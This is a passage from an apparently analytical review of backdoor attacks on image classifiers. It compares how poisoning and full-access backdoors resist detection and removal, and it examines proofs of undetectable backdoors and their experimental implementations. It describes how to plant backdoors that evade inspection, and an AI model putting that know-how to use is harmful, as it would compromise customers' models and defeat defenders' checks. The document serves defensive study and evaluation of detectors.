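*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method for this situation that checks each image as it arrives rather than judging the model in advance. An off-the-shelf segmentation program divides the image into regions, and TRIM sets aside the largest, which probably contain the main object or the background. It then removes each remaining region in turn, fills the gap with plausible content, and submits the result to the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. Finally, it fills in all the suspicious regions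 of the original image together and uses the classifier's label for the repaired image. It also stores a description of each region it examines, so it can recognise a trigger it has seen before without repeating the queries.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's best results across several datasets and trigger types are an attack success rate of 1.16% and a clean accuracy of 87.87%. Their method relies on the trigger occupying a region that is not too large and can be separated from the rest of the image. Their tests include blended and scattered triggers, but a warp of the whole image leaves no separate region to remove, and the size limit would exclude one covering the whole image. A clean classifier can also cause false alarms, since a small detail, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, may legitimately decide the label.

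TRIM can also miss a trigger when an image contains two. If one is strong enough to determine the label alone, removing the weaker one doesn't change the label, so TRIM leaves it in place. TRIM may catch the weaker trigger in a later image, once it has stored the stronger one and can recognise it. The customer can't learn from TRIM that the model has a backdoor until a triggered image arrives.

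## The view that full access leaves a larger anomaly

On this view, full access makes a backdoor easier to find because the adversary can train the trigger in more thoroughly. A black-box poisoner can't check whether the trigger works or decide how long to train the network. An adversary who runs the training can add as many triggered images as it likes, measure the attack success rate as it goes, and keep training until nearly every triggered image gets the target label.

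Heavy training on triggered images should concentrate the backdoor in a few neurons. The trigger is often the only thing these images have in common, so strengthening the neurons that respond to it lowers the loss on all of them at once. Gradient descent keeps strengthening those neurons as long as doing so lowers the loss. An adversary who edits the weights can produce the same concentration without training. DFBA alters one neuron in every layer except the last, which is about as concentrated as a backdoor can be.

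Parameter scans look for neurons of this kind. These neurons also make trigger inversion easier, because any pattern that activates them will lead to the target class. The small patterns that Neural Cleanse found in the two TrojanNN models are consistent with this explanation.

### Trigger-activated change

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how strongly each part of a network responds to a trigger. Let F_k(x) be the output of channel k for a clean image x, and T(x) the same image with the trigger. For n clean images,

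TAC_k = (1/n) Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖.

Suppose a channel outputs a single number, which the trigger raises from 0.2 to 5.2 on one image, from 0.4 to 5.0 on another and from 0.3 to 4.8 on a third. The changes are 5.0, 4.6 and 4.5, which average to a TAC of 4.7. A channel whose output changes by 0.1 or 0.2 on each image has a TAC of at most 0.2 and probably contributes little to the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues plotted TAC for 512 channels of a common network, ResNet18, under a range of attacks. The values were much higher in backdoored models than in clean ones, and a few channels stood out from the rest. The researchers could disable the backdoor in a BadNets model, while largely preserving normal behaviour, by removing the channels with the highest TAC. They also found that when a fine-tuning defence repaired models from ten attacks, the largest weight changes were again in a few neurons.

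An inspector can't use TAC as a test, because computing it requires the trigger. High TAC means a backdoor has left something conspicuous in the network, but a detector still has to find it without knowing where to look. The plots also only partly support the view that full access leaves the larger anomaly. BadNets, which needs only poisoned data, produced prominent channels too, and Xu and colleagues did not compare TAC values by the adversary's access.

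### How far a backdoored model's task is from the honest one

A team at Indiana University Bloomington, working in the TrojAI programme, derived a more general explanation of why heavy training should leave a larger anomaly. It treats a classifier as having learned a distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of image and label. A clean model learns the distribution of normal data. A backdoored model learns one in which triggered images with the target label are far more common. The task distance d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of image–label pairs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

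Let B be the set of images on which the trigger works, and T(B) the same images with the trigger added. Pr(B) and Pr(T(B)) are the probabilities of meeting such images in normal data. The distance then depends on Pr(B) and three other quantities:

- **β** compares the weight that the backdoored model gives to triggered images with the normal probability of the same images without the trigger. Training heavily on triggered images raises it.
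- **κ** is Pr(B) / Pr(T(B)). It is large if the trigger hardly ever occurs naturally.
- **Δ** measures how far the adversary's treatment of triggered images departs from their normal labels. It is 0 if such images would have had the same labels anyway, and 1 if the labels never agree.

The theorem applies when κβ is at least 1, which means that triggered images are at least as common in the backdoored task as in normal data. In that case,

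(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B),

where Z = 1 − Pr(T(B)) + β · Pr(B) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the trigger works on half of all images, so Pr(B) = 0.5, and triggered images make up 0.0001 of normal data. If β = 0.1, then Z is about 1.05 and the upper bound is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048. Cutting β to 0.01 lowers the upper bound to about 0.005. In this example, the lower bound is at most 0.0001 below the upper bound, so β almost completely determines the distance.

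Δ matters more when the trigger is common in normal images. Suppose the trigger is a grassy background, which 4% of them have, and the target class is "cow". With Pr(B) = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.0495. If nearly all the grassy images already show cows, Δ is close to 0 and the lower bound falls to about 0.01. If none of them do, Δ is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

The upper bound equals the share of triggered images in the distribution that the backdoored model has learned. If that distribution matches the poisoned training set, the bound is the poisoning rate, so an adversary who poisons 5% of the data creates a task distance of at most 0.05. This is consistent with Fields and colleagues' outlier statistic, which tends to rise with the poisoning rate.

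Real backdoors are less precise than the ideal one in the theorem. A slightly altered trigger may still work, which enlarges the set of affected images, and a backdoored model may also change its answer on some images with no trigger. The Indiana team extends the formula to both effects. Each tends to increase the distance, so a more precise backdoor should be harder to detect.

The formula has no term for access. A poisoner influences β through the number of images it alters, while an adversary who runs the training can raise β or keep it low. The theorem therefore supports the claim that heavily trained backdoors leave larger anomalies, but it supports the claim about full access only if adversaries with full access do train their triggers in more heavily. It also bounds the distance between two tasks, not the success rate of any detector. The Indiana team argues that detectability follows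 from task distance, but a particular scan may still miss a large difference by searching in the wrong place.

### Twelve attacks after removal

The best evidence for this view comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 attacks and 17 defences. They tested only nine of the defences, all removal methods, against all 12 attacks. Four of the nine use pruning (disabling suspicious neurons) and five use fine-tuning (further training). Pruning works well only if the defender can tell the backdoor's neurons from the others, so how well it works is indirect evidence of how much those neurons stand out.

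Six of the attacks need only poisoned data. BadNets uses a patch, and Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Adap-blend does the same as Blend but gives some triggered images their correct labels, to make the backdoor less distinct. LC and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. AdvDoor's trigger is a faint perturbation that already pushes images towards the target class.

The other six attacks require full access. WaNet warps the image, IAD creates a different pattern for every image, and Bpp reduces the number of colour levels. SSDT's trigger varies between images and works only on chosen source classes. DFST adds a training step that discourages the network from relying on simple features, and DFBA edits the weights.

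Before any defence, every attack had a success rate above 90% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average success rate after the four pruning methods and after the five fine-tuning methods.

| Attack | What the adversary controls | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Training data | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend | Training data | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| AdvDoor | Training data | 44.6% | 57.4% |
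| LC | Training data | 38.0% | 22.6% |
| Narcissus | Training data | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Adap-blend | Training data | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| WaNet | Data and training | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| IAD | Data and training | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Bpp | Data and training | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| SSDT | Data and training | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| DFST | Data and training | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| DFBA | Weights | 5.0% | 54.6% |

Xu and colleagues don't report averages by access, but these can be calculated from their tables. After pruning, the poisoning attacks kept a mean success rate of 51.1% and the full-access attacks 7.6%, and even the weakest poisoning attack succeeded more often than the strongest full-access attack. After fine-tuning, the means were 44.9% and 13.2%.

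Pruning also reduced clean accuracy less in the full-access models. Calculated the same way, the average drop was 0.85 percentage points in those models and 3.4 points in the models with poisoning attacks. One would expect this if full access had left the backdoor in neurons that do little else.

DFBA shows that an anomaly can be easy for one defence to find and hard for another. All four pruning methods cut its success rate below 10%, but two of the fine-tuning methods left it at 100%. DFBA was also the only attack that reduced clean accuracy below 90% (to 88.99%) before any defence was applied, which might make a customer suspicious.

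WaNet's classification is disputable. Xu and colleagues list it among data-poisoning attacks in their introduction, but say in their review of attacks that it requires control of training. Moving it to the poisoning group would change the pruning means to 44.2% and 8.6%, which is still a large gap.

### How well the gap holds up

The choice of dataset and attacks matters more. Xu and colleagues repeated part of the test, with eight of the attacks and three of the defences, on German traffic signs and on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. On ImageNet200, the mean success rate after defence was 52.8% for poisoning attacks and 37.2% for full-access attacks, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-10.

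Two of the poisoning attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, account for much of what remains. Both use a surrogate model, which the adversary trains separately and uses to work out a trigger that will suit the victim's model. They still qualify as black-box poisoning, because the adversary never touches the victim's model, but they take more data and skill than sticking a patch on some images. Their triggers exploit features that a clean network already associates with the target class, so the victim's network has less to learn. Leaving them out gives the following means, again calculated from the tables of Xu and colleagues:

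| Dataset and defences | All poisoning attacks | Without AdvDoor and Narcissus | Full-access attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four pruning methods | 51.1% | 44.4% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, five fine-tuning methods | 44.9% | 36.9% | 13.2% |
| Traffic signs, three methods | 36.5% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet200, three methods | 52.8% | 24.6% | 37.2% |

On ImageNet200, the order reverses. Only BadNets and Blend remain in the poisoning group, so this is weak evidence that full access makes removal harder. But the reversal shows that the ImageNet200 result depends on two sophisticated poisoning attacks.

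Of the three defences tested on ImageNet200, channel-Lipschitz pruning is the closest to a parameter scan. It left the poisoning attacks with a mean success rate of 68.7% and the full-access attacks with 70.2%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 42.3% and 3.2%. The gap in the overall ImageNet200 means came entirely from the other two defences, both fine-tuning methods.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check from another laboratory in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They tested the same four pruning methods on two attacks that need only poisoned data (BadNets and Blend) and three that involve control of training (WaNet, IAD and LIRA, which learns an imperceptible trigger). On CIFAR-10, the mean attack success rate after pruning, calculated from their table, was 45.9% for the poisoning attacks and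 32.9% for the others. The corresponding rates were 84.2% and 22.8% on traffic signs, and 37.0% and 22.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

The full-access means include two results that need to be treated with caution. Channel-Lipschitz pruning left the WaNet model on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 10.23% and an attack success rate of 100%. The pruning had evidently damaged the model so badly that it gave almost every image the target label. Pruning did similar damage to the WaNet model on traffic signs. Without these two results, the full-access means fall to 27.1% on CIFAR-10 and 14.7% on traffic signs, so the gap widens.

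The two laboratories found a gap in the same direction, but their individual results differ widely. Adversarial neuron pruning, which looks for neurons that are sensitive to noise in their weights, reduced Blend's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.33% in Xu and colleagues' test but only to 91.12% in Iwahana and colleagues' test. The fine-tuning method FT-SAM reduced BadNets' success rate on traffic signs to 0.48% in one test and left it at 100% in the other. Iwahana and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data instead of 5% and gave most defences more clean images, and the tests probably differed in other ways. Because results vary so much between laboratories, a mean over a handful of attacks is only a rough guide.

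### Detection scores

Removing a backdoor doesn't show that a detector would have found it, so the view also needs a comparison of detection results by access.

The detection results of Xu and colleagues can't supply the comparison, because they ran the five model-inspection methods only on an attack of their own. That attack assumes full access and takes parameter scans into account during training, and at a 5% poisoning rate it kept average success rates above 90% after both pruning and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained 20 models at each of three poisoning rates and counted how many each method flagged:

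| Method | 5% poisoning | 1% poisoning | 0.5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| TABOR | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| UNICORN | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Even Neural Cleanse's five detections may mean little, because it also flagged a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 models in the CBD comparison. UNICORN's zeros have a different explanation from FeatureRE's, since UNICORN tended to report every class as a target, even in clean models, and Xu and colleagues apparently did not count those reports as detections.

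Iwahana and colleagues come closer to comparing access groups. Their method has to identify the target class before it can remove a backdoor. For each class, it computes the smallest single shift in the network's features, just before the final layer, that would move all the clean images into that class. Training a backdoor into the network pulls the boundary of the target class towards the other images, so the shift for that class should be unusually small. The method scores each class by subtracting the mean shift size from that class's shift size and dividing by the standard deviation. A strongly negative score suggests a backdoor.

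| Model | What the adversary controls | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | −1.48 | −1.52 | −2.45 |
| BadNets | Training data | −2.35 | −2.77 | −6.39 |
| Blend | Training data | −2.60 | −2.99 | −5.36 |
| WaNet | Data and training | −2.91 | −3.88 | −6.43 |
| IAD | Data and training | −2.92 | −4.65 | −6.85 |
| LIRA | Data and training | −2.62 | −2.86 | −4.18 |

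The table gives the lowest score in each model. On CIFAR-10, the mean is −2.48 for the poisoning attacks and −2.82 for the full-access attacks. The means are −2.88 and −3.80 on traffic signs, and −5.88 and −5.82 on Tiny ImageNet. The full-access attacks left a somewhat larger anomaly on the first two datasets but not on the third. The CIFAR-10 scores couldn't have differed much, because with ten classes no score can fall below −3.

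The difference would not have mattered to an inspector, because the method flagged the right class in every backdoored model in the table and no class in the clean ones, with thresholds of −2.0 on the first two datasets and −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet. LIRA's anomaly was also smaller than Blend's on traffic signs and the smallest of the five on Tiny ImageNet, even though LIRA requires control of training.

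### Faint triggers as another explanation

The attacks in these comparisons differ in their triggers as well as in the adversary's access. WaNet, IAD and Bpp use triggers designed to be hard to see, whereas BadNets uses a visible patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack that changes an image only slightly needs more influential features inside the network to produce the target label. The channel-Lipschitz inequality is consistent with this, since a faint trigger can produce a high TAC only in a very sensitive channel. On this account, WaNet leaves a large anomaly because its trigger is faint, and would do so no matter who trained the model.

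Xu and colleagues used a modified form of BTI-DBF's feature search to test how distinct each backdoor was in a CIFAR-10 network's features. The backdoors from WaNet, IAD and Bpp were prominent, while those from AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend were much less so. The attacks divide the same way by access, but their triggers could also explain the difference. AdvDoor and Narcissus use faint triggers too, but theirs already resemble the target class to a neural network, so the backdoor can work without such a strong separate response to the trigger.

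A further experiment favours the trigger explanation. Xu and colleagues added their method for making a backdoor less conspicuous to the training of existing attacks, then applied adversarial neuron pruning. BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend became much harder to remove, but WaNet, IAD and Bpp improved only slightly. If heavy training had been the main cause of the large anomalies in these last three attacks, the change in training should have helped them more. The researchers think these three depend on prominent features because their changes to the image are so small.

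### The same trigger with more access

To isolate the effect of access, an experimenter would plant the same trigger twice, once by poisoning the data and once by controlling the training, and then run the same detectors on both sets of models. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Iwahana and colleagues report such a test. Xu and colleagues do report several similar comparisons for backdoor removal, and these go against the view that full access leaves the larger anomaly.

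One comparison on CIFAR-10 kept the trigger of the paper's own attack but left out the part of the training meant to hide it, so the model was trained in the ordinary way on poisoned data. On InceptionNeXt, the success rate before any defence was about 97% with either ordinary training or the attack's original controlled training. FT-SAM cut this to 2.37% with ordinary training, but only to 92.02% with controlled training. Channel-Lipschitz pruning had almost no effect on either. On ResNet18, both defences could remove the backdoor after ordinary training.

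They also tried to achieve the same concealment by controlling only the poisoned images, as a black-box poisoner would have to. The most successful version worked on 90.78% of triggered images before any defence and on 5.84% after channel-Lipschitz pruning. They pursued only one approach, so a better data-only method may exist, but with this trigger, control of the training made the backdoor harder to remove.

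The amount of poisoning can matter as much as access. Xu and colleagues also tested a dirty-label version of their attack on CIFAR-10, with the same trigger and full control of the training. Before any defence, its success rate was 100% at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. After FT-SAM, it was 0%, 46.97% and 99.04% respectively. The task-distance theorem would suggest this pattern, since fewer triggered images mean a lower β. Channel-Lipschitz pruning gave a less orderly result, leaving success rates of 100%, 40.83% and 97.03% at the same poisoning rates. The clean-label version's success rate after FT-SAM hardly depended on the amount of poisoning, staying between 76.92% and 80.07%.

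An adversary who controls training can thus leave a backdoor that a standard defence erases completely or one that it barely affects. WaNet, IAD and Bpp leave large anomalies, but their designers concentrated on hiding the trigger in the image, and inspectors can't count on an adversary with full access to do the same.

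## The view that full access can hide a backdoor from any efficient test

An adversary who runs the training can carry out any poisoning attack by adding the same triggered images to the data and training the network in the ordinary way. No test of the finished model could distinguish this adversary from one who only poisoned the data. An adversary with full access can also change the loss, the weights or the random numbers used in training. The best full-access attack is therefore at least as hard to find as the best poisoning attack.

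Let adv(D, a) measure how well a detector D separates clean models from models backdoored by attack a, from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). An attack's exposure is the highest value that any detector reaches against it. If P is the set of poisoning attacks and F the set of full-access attacks, then

min_{a ∈ F} max_D adv(D, a) ≤ min_{a ∈ P} max_D adv(D, a),

because F contains everything in P. The comparison is fair only if the inspector holds the same material in both cases and both adversaries need the same attack success rate and clean accuracy.

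The inequality compares the attack with the lowest exposure in each set, and the averages can be ordered the other way. Suppose three poisoning attacks have exposures of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three attacks that require full access have exposures of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. The second group is slightly easier to find on average (0.65 against 0.63), but an adversary who wants to stay hidden will choose the attack at 0.1. The conspicuous backdoors that WaNet, IAD and Bpp left in the tests by Xu and colleagues are therefore compatible with this view. Those results help an inspector judge how many existing attacks a detector will catch, but whether a passing result rules out a skilled adversary depends on the attack that is hardest to detect.

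The inequality also allows full access and poisoning to hide backdoors equally well, so showing that full access is a real advantage requires an attack that hides better than poisoning can. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's early study of handcrafted backdoors (2022) showed that changing a network's weights directly could plant backdoors that evaded existing defences. Later detectors might still find such backdoors, so Goldwasser and colleagues looked for ones that no efficient detector, existing or future, could find.

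### Undetectability as a guessing game

Their definition amounts to a game in which a referee tosses a coin and runs either an honest training algorithm or a backdooring algorithm. A tester receives the resulting model and guesses which algorithm produced it. The tester may know both algorithms but not the adversary's secret key. The tester's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, ignoring the sign. A tester who is right 50% of the time has an advantage of 0, one who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

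A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

Here A is the tester, h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and an output of 1 means that A flags the model as backdoored. The security parameter n sets the size of the problem. A tester is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A tester that needs 2^n steps is not efficient. At n = 200 it would take about 10^60 steps, compared with 8 million for n³. The advantage is "negligible" if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other such fraction as n grows. Both terms describe growth, so a theorem of this kind doesn't by itself guarantee that a particular computer can't detect a backdoor in a network of a particular size.

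In the white-box version of this definition, the tester has the weights, while in the black-box version the tester can only submit queries. The white-box version is stronger because a tester with the weights can also run the model on any input.

Either version requires the backdoored model to be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. If it were noticeably less accurate, a tester could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy on ordinary images.

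### Three theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption most of cryptography shares. These one-way functions make digital signatures possible. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one. A valid signature inside the input triggers the backdoor, and on all other inputs the backdoored model answers exactly as the original would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two models differ.

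This remains true even if the tester can read the weights, so trigger inversion would fail against such a backdoor. Inspecting the parameters might still reveal it, because the network has to contain something that checks signatures, and the construction doesn't disguise it. The guarantee is therefore only black-box. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

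The second theorem is white-box and covers random Fourier features, an older method of training two-class classifiers. The classifier has the form

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))),

where the honest algorithm draws the directions g_i from a normal distribution and the offsets b_i uniformly at random, and learns only the weights w_i. The backdooring algorithm uses the same data and the same learning procedure, and tampers only with the random directions. Its output is indistinguishable from an honest model if a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard.

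In CLWE, a tester sees pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, e is a small error and γ is a large number. In the second case, y almost completely determines z, but the value wraps around so often that the relationship is hard to see without knowing s. Earlier work showed that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and they base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on that belief.

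Because only the random numbers differ, a customer could receive a backdoored model even with proof that the supplier had run the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be used by anyone who learns how the adversary changed one input, because the same change works on any other.

The third theorem is also white-box and covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It assumes that detection in sparse PCA is computationally hard. The same problem comes up below in work on ordinary image classifiers.

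| Model class | What the tester receives | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Architecture, weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers (through CLWE) |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Architecture, weights and training data | Sparse PCA detection is hard |

In both white-box cases, the adversary controls the random draw of the hidden layer, which a poisoner can't influence. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning is unlikely to achieve white-box undetectability, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces. They base this judgement on known defences and don't prove it, but if they are right, full access gives the adversary a strict advantage over poisoning.

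### From random features to ordinary networks

Modern image classifiers train all their layers, so the two white-box theorems don't apply to them. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable and non-replicable in networks trained by any method, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but becomes very hard to understand, and a supplier might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes the obfuscated versions of any two equivalent programs of the same size impossible to tell apart efficiently.

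Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and this form of obfuscation still takes far too much computation for practical use. The theorem also requires clean models to be obfuscated. If honest suppliers publish ordinary weights, an inspector can reject any obfuscated model.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to obtain a white-box guarantee for standard pre-trained classifiers without obfuscation. Such a guarantee needs a clean reference that the backdoored model can't be distinguished from. The honest weights of a random-features model follow a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. The researchers therefore used the original model with random noise added to some of its weights as their clean reference. The noise is small enough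 that this model should give the same labels as the original on nearly all inputs. In the backdoored model, the noise varies more along one secret direction, so detecting the backdoor means detecting this extra variation.

### Sparse PCA detection

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions in which data vary most. In the detection problem, a tester receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to choose between two hypotheses:

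- **Null:** every sample comes from N(0, I), so the d numbers are independent and each has variance 1.
- **Alternative:** every sample comes from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), so the variance is 1 + θ along a secret direction v and 1 in every direction at right angles to it.

The vector v has length 1, and only k of its d entries are nonzero, which is why the problem is called sparse. If d = 512, k = 22, θ = 2.2 and the nonzero entries are equal in size, each affected number has a variance of 1.1 instead of 1. Ten samples are too few to detect that difference by checking each number separately. With enough samples and unlimited time, a tester could examine every set of 22 positions, but there are about 2 × 10^38 such sets.

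Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem with a constant advantage when k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than k√(log d / t). The evidence is a link to the planted clique problem, the problem of deciding whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Despite decades of work, no one has found an efficient method for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

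A successful backdoor detector could be used to solve the sparse PCA detection problem. Suppose someone has such a detector and a set of samples that may come from either the null or the alternative hypothesis. They scale the samples to the size of the reference model's noise, then add them to the original weights instead of that noise. The result is distributed exactly like a clean reference model under the null hypothesis and exactly like a backdoored model under the alternative. Running the detector on this model therefore distinguishes the two hypotheses with the same advantage. If sparse PCA detection is infeasible, the detector can't exist.

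For a network with several altered layers, Choudhary and colleagues consider a sequence of models, each with one more layer switched from clean noise to backdoored noise. Each switch gives the tester at most a vanishing advantage, so the total advantage over a fixed number of switches also vanishes.

### Results on image classifiers

The attack was tested on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), each trained on three datasets and repeated with ten random seeds. The last column of the table shows what remained of the backdoor after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images.

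| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | Attack success rate | Success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
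| House numbers | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable elsewhere. On traffic signs, the standard deviation across seeds was between 24 and 29 percentage points. Some of the successes also came from weaknesses that existed without the backdoor. The same triggers made the clean ConvNet classify 28.6% of house-number images as the target class, and made the clean ViT do so for 18.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

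The researchers then ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on ten backdoored and ten clean models for each of the nine combinations. The mean advantage was 0.12, which they call close to random guessing. The raw counts for two of the detectors are even closer to chance. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. Because the advantage ignores the sign of the difference, chance alone pushes it above zero in small samples. A detector that flagged a third of all models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.17 in groups of ten.

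UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones. If the 180 verdicts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so UNICORN may have picked up a weak signal. It did best on ResNet-18 models for house numbers, where it flagged nine of ten backdoored models and four of ten clean ones, and on ViT models for traffic signs, where it flagged five backdoored models and no clean ones.

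### Whether the proof covers the tested models

Clean accuracy alone separates some of the backdoored models from the reference models, which the theorem implies no efficient test can do. The paper reports a loss of clean accuracy of 1.5 to 8.5 points, though its table gives losses from 0.2 points (ViT on CIFAR-10) to 9.1 points (ResNet-18 on house numbers). The noise-added reference models lost at most 0.24 points. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models had a mean accuracy of 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones had a mean of 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both are roughly normally distributed, flagging every model below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored models and about 2% of the references, an advantage above 0.9. A customer with a single model and no reference would find the decision harder, and the test would do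 little to detect the backdoored ViT models, whose accuracy barely changed.

The likely explanation is that the backdoor signal in these experiments was much too strong for the hardness assumption. For ResNet-18 with d = 512 and ten altered columns of weights, √(log d / t) is about 0.79, so θ/k should be well below 0.79. The paper's appendix lists values between 419 and 1,164 for ResNet-18 and of at least 128 for the other networks. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these values are compatible with the theorem because they don't rise systematically with d. The condition does concern growth, so no finite set of models can violate it, but when the signal is hundreds of times above the threshold, the theorem gives no reason to think that these particular models are hard to inspect. The only evidence so far that their backdoors are hard to detect is that three existing detectors failed to find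 them.

In the tested ResNet-18 models, a tester with a trusted copy of the original weights could easily detect the backdoor with ordinary PCA. With θ/k at 419, about 95% of the total squared size of the changes would lie along a single direction, compared with about 13% for pure noise. The theorem allows the tester to have such a copy, since sparse PCA is supposed to be hard even after the tester subtracts the original weights and looks only at the changes. A customer with a trusted copy could more simply reject any file that doesn't match it, so the attack mainly threatens customers who have only the altered file.

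The choice of reference model also limits the guarantee, even if the signal were weak enough. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a backdoored model with what honest training produces. Choudhary and colleagues compare it with an honest model to which someone has added noise, which suppliers have no obvious reason to do. A test that recognised the noise would flag both the backdoored model and the reference, so it would have no advantage in the game. It could still be useful in a repository where nobody adds noise to honest models. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must not reject a model that behaves like a clean one, as the reference does. That is a reasonable standard if a detector must prove that a backdoor is present, but an inspector who only wants to know which models to suspect can accept a few odd but harmless ones being flagged.

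The reference model doesn't behave exactly like the original either. The two agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. At the lower figure, they would disagree on 283 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The discrepancy is small, and the theorem allows some disagreement on images near a decision boundary.

The guarantee is also weaker than the earlier ones because it doesn't specify how fast the tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow. An advantage of 1/log d would satisfy it, and at d = 512 that is still 0.16. The signature theorem guarantees a negligible advantage, which shrinks much faster. Nobody has proved any of the hardness assumptions behind these results. Cryptographers have tested the lattice assumptions intensively because so much encryption depends on them, but an efficient algorithm for the underlying problem would remove the guarantee in each case.

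### The random-features backdoor in working code

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the white-box backdoor based on CLWE requires specialised cryptographic software. They built it using only two standard Python libraries for scientific computing and concluded that such software isn't needed.

In the researchers' main experiment, each input had 64 numbers and the secret key affected ten of them. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one trained on the same data. Adding the key to an input reversed the classifier's answer 86.9% of the time. The theory predicts a rate near 100%, and they traced the shortfall to a loosely chosen parameter. With a stricter choice, the rate rose to at least 99.8%.

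A random fake key reversed the classifier's answer 48.9% of the time. With two classes, this means the answer after the change is essentially unrelated to the answer before it. The classifier is therefore very sensitive to changes of this kind, and the true key adds control over the result.

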